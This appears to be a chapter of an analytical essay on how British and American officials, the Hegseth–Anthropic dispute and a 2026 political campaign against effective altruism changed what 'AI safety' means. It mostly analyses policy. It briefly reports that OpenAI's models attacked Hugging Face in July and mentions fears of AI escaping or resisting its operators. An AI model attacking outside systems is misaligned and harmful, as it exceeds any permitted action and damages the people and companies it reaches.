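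Shared teams would help when a safeguard against one harm causes another. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* cites evidence that methods for reducing abusive language have biased models against marginalised groups. A team that measured only abuse could easily miss this bias. But a merged team has one budget and one manager. If that manager cares mainly about biological weapons, or mainly about bias, the other subject may get less attention than it did when it had its own team.

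## How governments and political opponents changed what AI safety means, 2025 and 2026

While researchers debated whether AI safety should cover every harm, Britain and the United States narrowed the work of their AI safety institutes. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from the names of these institutes, which they had founded in the week of the Bletchley summit. In 2026 American officials attacked effective altruism by name, and some people began to understand "AI safety" as a label for one political side.

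### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explains that the new name reflects a focus on national security and crime, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

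In the same press release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's original remit. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Rishi Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. But the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If he was right, the institute was mainly giving up work that Sunak had promised but that it had done little of.

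Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said it was unclear whether the government still planned to deal with such harms. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was addressing bias in other ways, such as a Fairness Innovation Challenge that supports remedies for discrimination. This answers only part of the complaint, because supporting outside projects is different from having government scientists test the leading models for bias. Kyle also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, so loss of control stayed in the remit.

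On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The table compares what the two governments announced.

| Danger | Britain | United States |
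|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Central to the remit | Central, as "demonstrable risks" |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | New team on criminal misuse | Not mentioned |
| Hidden flaws in foreign AI systems | Tests of models from any country | A main task, including the search for backdoors |
| AI that escapes human control | Kept, according to Kyle's letter | Not mentioned |
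| Bias and discrimination | Left to other parts of the department | Not mentioned |

Lutnick's word "demonstrable" matters because in 2025 a tester could measure whether a model gave useful help with a chemical weapon, while the case for loss of control still rested largely on argument. The incidents of 2026 have made it easier to present loss of control as a demonstrable risk too.

People disagreed about how much had changed in Washington. MacKenzie, writing on behalf of an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation, and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because he had promised both to free innovators from security standards and to make sure they met them.

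Critics of the Bletchley summit had feared that concern about extinction would push discrimination off the agenda. The British government did drop discrimination from its institute's remit, but it gave national security and crime as its reasons. The new remits fit the part of the catastrophe account that concerns deliberate misuse. They also give engineers a role, since CAISI's tasks include helping companies write voluntary standards.

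### Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth denounced effective altruism in a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models, not over extinction. The Pentagon wanted to use them for every lawful purpose. According to Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and on letting AI alone decide to kill.

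*Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026) reproduces Hegseth's post of 27 February, in which he accused the company of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to force the military into submission. He also announced that no firm doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that President Trump declared a government-wide ban on the company's tools, which the Council considers legally dubious. The Pentagon's top research official, Emil Michael, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a liar with a "God-complex".

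Hegseth made a serious argument, that voters can remove a government that misuses its army but can't remove the head of a software company. Wiblin rejects the charge that Anthropic was being undemocratic, pointing out that Hegseth could simply have ended the contract. That is a good argument against punishing Anthropic, but it doesn't settle how much control a supplier should have once an army depends on its product.

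A safety engineer would describe Anthropic's two restrictions as limits on a system's operating conditions, and researchers on social harm have opposed automated surveillance for years. Neither restriction depends on longtermism or a theory of superintelligence, but Hegseth treated both as effective altruism.

### The campaign of September 2026

The larger campaign began after leaders of AI companies asked for a slowdown. Worry had been growing since OpenAI reported that in July its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 12 September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed.

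On the Monday, Trump replied in six posts on his social network. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax, compared it to warnings about climate change, and said the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". Vice-President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

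Other officials criticized effective altruism by name. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, describes an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

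A memo then began to circulate in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The adviser wrote that effective altruism puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The line about shrimp refers to effective altruists who study whether shrimp can suffer. It may well put voters off the movement, but being wrong about shrimp would not make someone wrong about whether an AI will resist its operators.

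### China, regulation and an unelected network

The administration's best argument is that if advanced AI brings great military and economic power, and China would keep building it while the United States paused, a pause would hand that power to China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, was already making this case in January. Fortune (2026) reports that he equated calls for more safety measures with deliberately abandoning the race.

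This is a strong objection to a pause by one country, but a weaker one to an agreement that binds both countries, which is what some of the company leaders wanted. Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would let nothing stand in the way of AI, but he did not say where Xi had announced this, as Stan (2026) points out in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. In an article that weekend, China's minister of state security had warned that AI endangered his country's security and had also called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition". A Chinese government that believes both might want an agreement and might also cheat on it, so any agreement would need a way for each side to check on the other.

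The argument also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it, which people who fear loss of control deny. If they are right, the country that wins the race will be the first to have an AI it can't manage, but if they are wrong, a country that slows down could lose a great deal for no benefit. The two sides can't settle their disagreement about China without settling whether the builder would control the AI.

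The second argument is about money. Trump called AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history, and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports a fear in the administration that any slowdown could bring down the stock market. Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. One possible explanation is that AI leaders are sincere. An opinion piece published by the Daily Caller News Foundation offered another, claiming that a licensing scheme proposed in the Senate would have given large AI companies a cartel that kept out smaller competitors. Whether regulation would bankrupt the leading companies or protect them depends on the rules.

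The third argument is that a small, unelected network has manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Sacks calls this network the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a phrase he was using by November 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported his claim that effective altruist billionaires were behind a $1 billion plot. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and has traced much of their money to a few donors. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for a Stanford student newspaper, Wang (2026) extends the charge to political action committees, research groups and industry leaders, and calls the effort premeditated.

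Much of this is accurate. But the technology companies that pay for congressional fellows are unelected too, and most campaigns are planned in advance. To show that the distrust is artificial, Sacks would need evidence that people would trust AI more if these groups didn't exist. Polls provide little such evidence, since Americans were no more worried about extinction in spring 2026 than three years earlier, even though the groups had much more money by then. The attack on Hugging Face, which no donor arranged, also gave people a reason to worry.

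Nobody has shown how the campaign affected public opinion. Forlini suggests that it may have backfired, because hostility to AI seems to have grown since it began, and cites Politico's poll on AI's danger to humanity. But Politico ran that poll from 13 to 15 September, as the campaign was starting, so it can't measure the campaign's effect.

### How effective altruists replied

Effective altruism has no official spokesperson. The closest thing to an official reply came in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), where Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He said that global health and development has received much more money for many years, and admitted that some of the movement's ideas are strange enough for people to misinterpret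 them in good faith. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if it meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

These replies correct the impression that the movement cares only about machines. They don't address the arguments about China and regulation, and they don't deny that effective altruists have influence. Hoeijmakers said the movement was now large enough to be "really influencing the world".

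Anthropic's leaders responded by distancing themselves from the movement. Amodei has insisted in interviews that he isn't an effective altruist, and Amanda Askell has said that effective altruism is "not a theme of the organization". Their opponents were not persuaded, and the White House memo named Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the movement's network.

### Critics who think the movement is too close to AI companies

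Trump's officials accused effective altruists of holding AI companies back. Williams (2026) makes almost the opposite charge in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that the movement has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Williams wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. In a related essay for the same magazine, Dan Hendrycks, who organised the 2023 statement on extinction, argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful machines and might risk human extinction to create it.

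Hendrycks's centre had received millions of dollars from effective altruist donors, and his essay shows that people can fear extinction and still distrust the movement. He has also found a real difficulty in the moral argument for preventing extinction. Bostrom's largest estimates of the value of the future included minds running on computers. Someone who values those minds as much as human ones might accept machines replacing humanity, provided the machines were happy. But holding that view in theory is very different from risking everyone's life for it, and the charge that people at the companies are taking that risk needs evidence about what they are doing.

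Williams's charge about the movement's closeness to Anthropic is easier to check. Some of the movement's donors invested in Anthropic, many people from the movement's programmes work there, and the company's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares. A charity that hopes for some of that money has a reason not to call for a halt to Anthropic's research. But Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 does not fully fit either accusation. It refused the Pentagon and asked the industry to slow down, but it also released more powerful models and filed to sell shares to the public.

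The share offering alarmed Torres, one of the two scholars who coined "TESCREAL". In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that the sale will bring the movement billions of dollars. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, expects much of the new AI wealth to pass through a few funders such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, and compares the total to ten times Andrew Carnegie's giving.

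Torres argues that the movement has already handled wealth badly. According to Torres, MacAskill and others spread the story that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, when he was flying on private jets. A group of the movement's charities also bought a country estate near Oxford for $18.5 million, and Torres writes that most members learned of it only from a post by Torres on Twitter. These cases are good evidence of poor judgement and secrecy at the top, but weak evidence about what Anthropic's staff will do, since the founders' pledges don't commit the money to AI safety or to the movement's charities. But the prediction about concentration doesn't depend on anybody's character, because if one or two funders distribute most of the money, researchers will have the same reason to avoid offending them that Cremer described in 2021.

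In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) attacks the movement from the left, as a philosophy that gave Silicon Valley's elite an excuse to hoard wealth. Some Democrats are hostile for other reasons. One donor, who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' claims about AI safety were "bullshit".

The writer Venkatesh Rao has known members of the rationalist community for almost twenty years and counts many as friends. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) uses "EA formation" for the larger network of donors, forums, safety researchers and AI companies. He thinks its members generally mean well but need checks on their power, because they can express doubt within a model but are bad at questioning the model itself. Someone may carefully lower a probability from 80 to 60 per cent without asking whether another moral tradition or practical experience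 might reveal something the calculation leaves out.

Effective altruists might answer Rao as Chappell answered Thorstad, by giving some probability to a different model in case theirs is mistaken. Rao would probably say that this turns doubt about the method into one more number for the method to process. That is a fair point, but a government still has to decide how much to spend on each danger, and it would be guessing just as much without the numbers. Rao relies on his long acquaintance with the people he criticises and doesn't compare them with other groups, such as economists and generals, who may be just as attached to their models.

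### The dispute over who is still an effective altruist

Many people who came to AI through effective altruism now say only that they work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours now focuses mainly on AI, and some local groups have dropped the movement's name. Compact, a magazine hostile to the movement, reports that many members renounced the label after scandals such as FTX, but argues that its ideas endure. It notes that six funders aligned with effective altruism gave $1.25 billion in 2025.

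There are honest reasons to drop the effective altruism name. A policy group that wants to work with both parties gains nothing from a dispute about shrimp welfare, and many newcomers to AI safety never belonged to the movement. But some effective altruists think their colleagues are losing sight of the original question of how to do the most good, to which AI safety was one answer. An organisation that stops comparing AI with malaria or factory farming will be slow to notice if AI safety is no longer the best answer.

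The same people complain that "AI safety" has become too broad. Introductory courses may cover discrimination, copyright and working conditions before catastrophe, and a few people have apparently finished one without realising that existential risk was a concern. Harding and Kirk-Giannini had complained that the field was too narrow. Both complaints may be accurate, because a course meant to attract newcomers can define the field more broadly than its donors do.

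According to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, some members of the movement expect it to fade away now that AI safety has a movement of its own, and others want to return to global health and animal welfare. The essay instead recommends that effective altruists work on neglected problems that advanced AI will bring, including the welfare of AI systems, machines that are too persuasive, and the concentration of power. Researchers on social harm may disagree that the concentration of power is neglected, since it is also a central concern of theirs.

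Other members mainly object to how the public sees them. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) argues that people are judging the movement by its loudest minority, who put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50 per cent. Olvera, a former diplomat, lists other things effective altruists have paid for, such as malaria prevention, work to remove lead from paint, and the final trial of a malaria vaccine. MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, was disappointed by the arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

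Olvera is probably right that the most pessimistic people are a minority. The median specialist in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the figure at only 3 per cent. But that is still alarming, and a member who believes it has good reason to speak up. Olvera also suspects, after many conversations, that more of the pessimists privately believe the chance is smaller but express certainty to spur people into action. This accusation is damaging because, if it is true, Sacks has a point when he tells the public to distrust their warnings. However, private conversations can't establish how common the practice is.

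### "AI safety" as a political allegiance

Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left. A Republican official who links AI safety with the movement may therefore assume that a safety researcher is a political opponent. But worry about AI remains common in both parties, and Curi and Caputo describe AI safety as a bipartisan issue. Forlini reports a fear that the attacks could break up the agreement on AI rules that the parties were quietly forming.

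It is harder to establish whether the attacks have hurt people who study other kinds of harm. Olvera offers the most direct testimony. Most of the people she knows in AI safety work on problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity, export controls, or how and when models break, and some of this work is close to ordinary engineering. Many of these people, she writes, "would rather not be called 'AI safety'". But she describes only her own acquaintances, and she doesn't report whether they disliked the label before September 2026.

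The dispute between Hegseth and Anthropic is stronger evidence that people can apply the effective altruism label to other concerns. Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons had supporters long before effective altruism existed, but an official who wanted to dismiss those limits could now do so by linking them to the movement. An engineer who recommends the same limits to the Pentagon may get the same response.

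The loss of official support for work on bias has a different explanation. Britain dropped the subject nineteen months before the campaign, under a Labour government that signed an agreement with Anthropic the same day. Lutnick objected to censorship and regulation, and his statement did not mention effective altruism. Researchers who study discrimination would probably have lost support in Washington even if nobody had worried about human extinction.

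Some of them also don't want to defend the label. AlgorithmWatch thinks that people who hail AI as humanity's saviour and people who call it an existential threat are both too extreme, and that both avoid the question of who is responsible for what AI does. An organisation with that view can criticise Trump's policy without defending Amodei, but it has to explain to officials and journalists that it belongs to neither camp.

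Better evidence would come from comparing grants, job advertisements and conference papers from before and after the campaign, and from asking engineers and researchers on social harm whether they had changed how they described their work. Counting uses of the word "safety" would not be enough. A researcher who tests whether an AI system can break into a power station might have called the project AI safety in 2023 and AI security in 2026, so a search for the old term would show a decline even though the research had continued unchanged.
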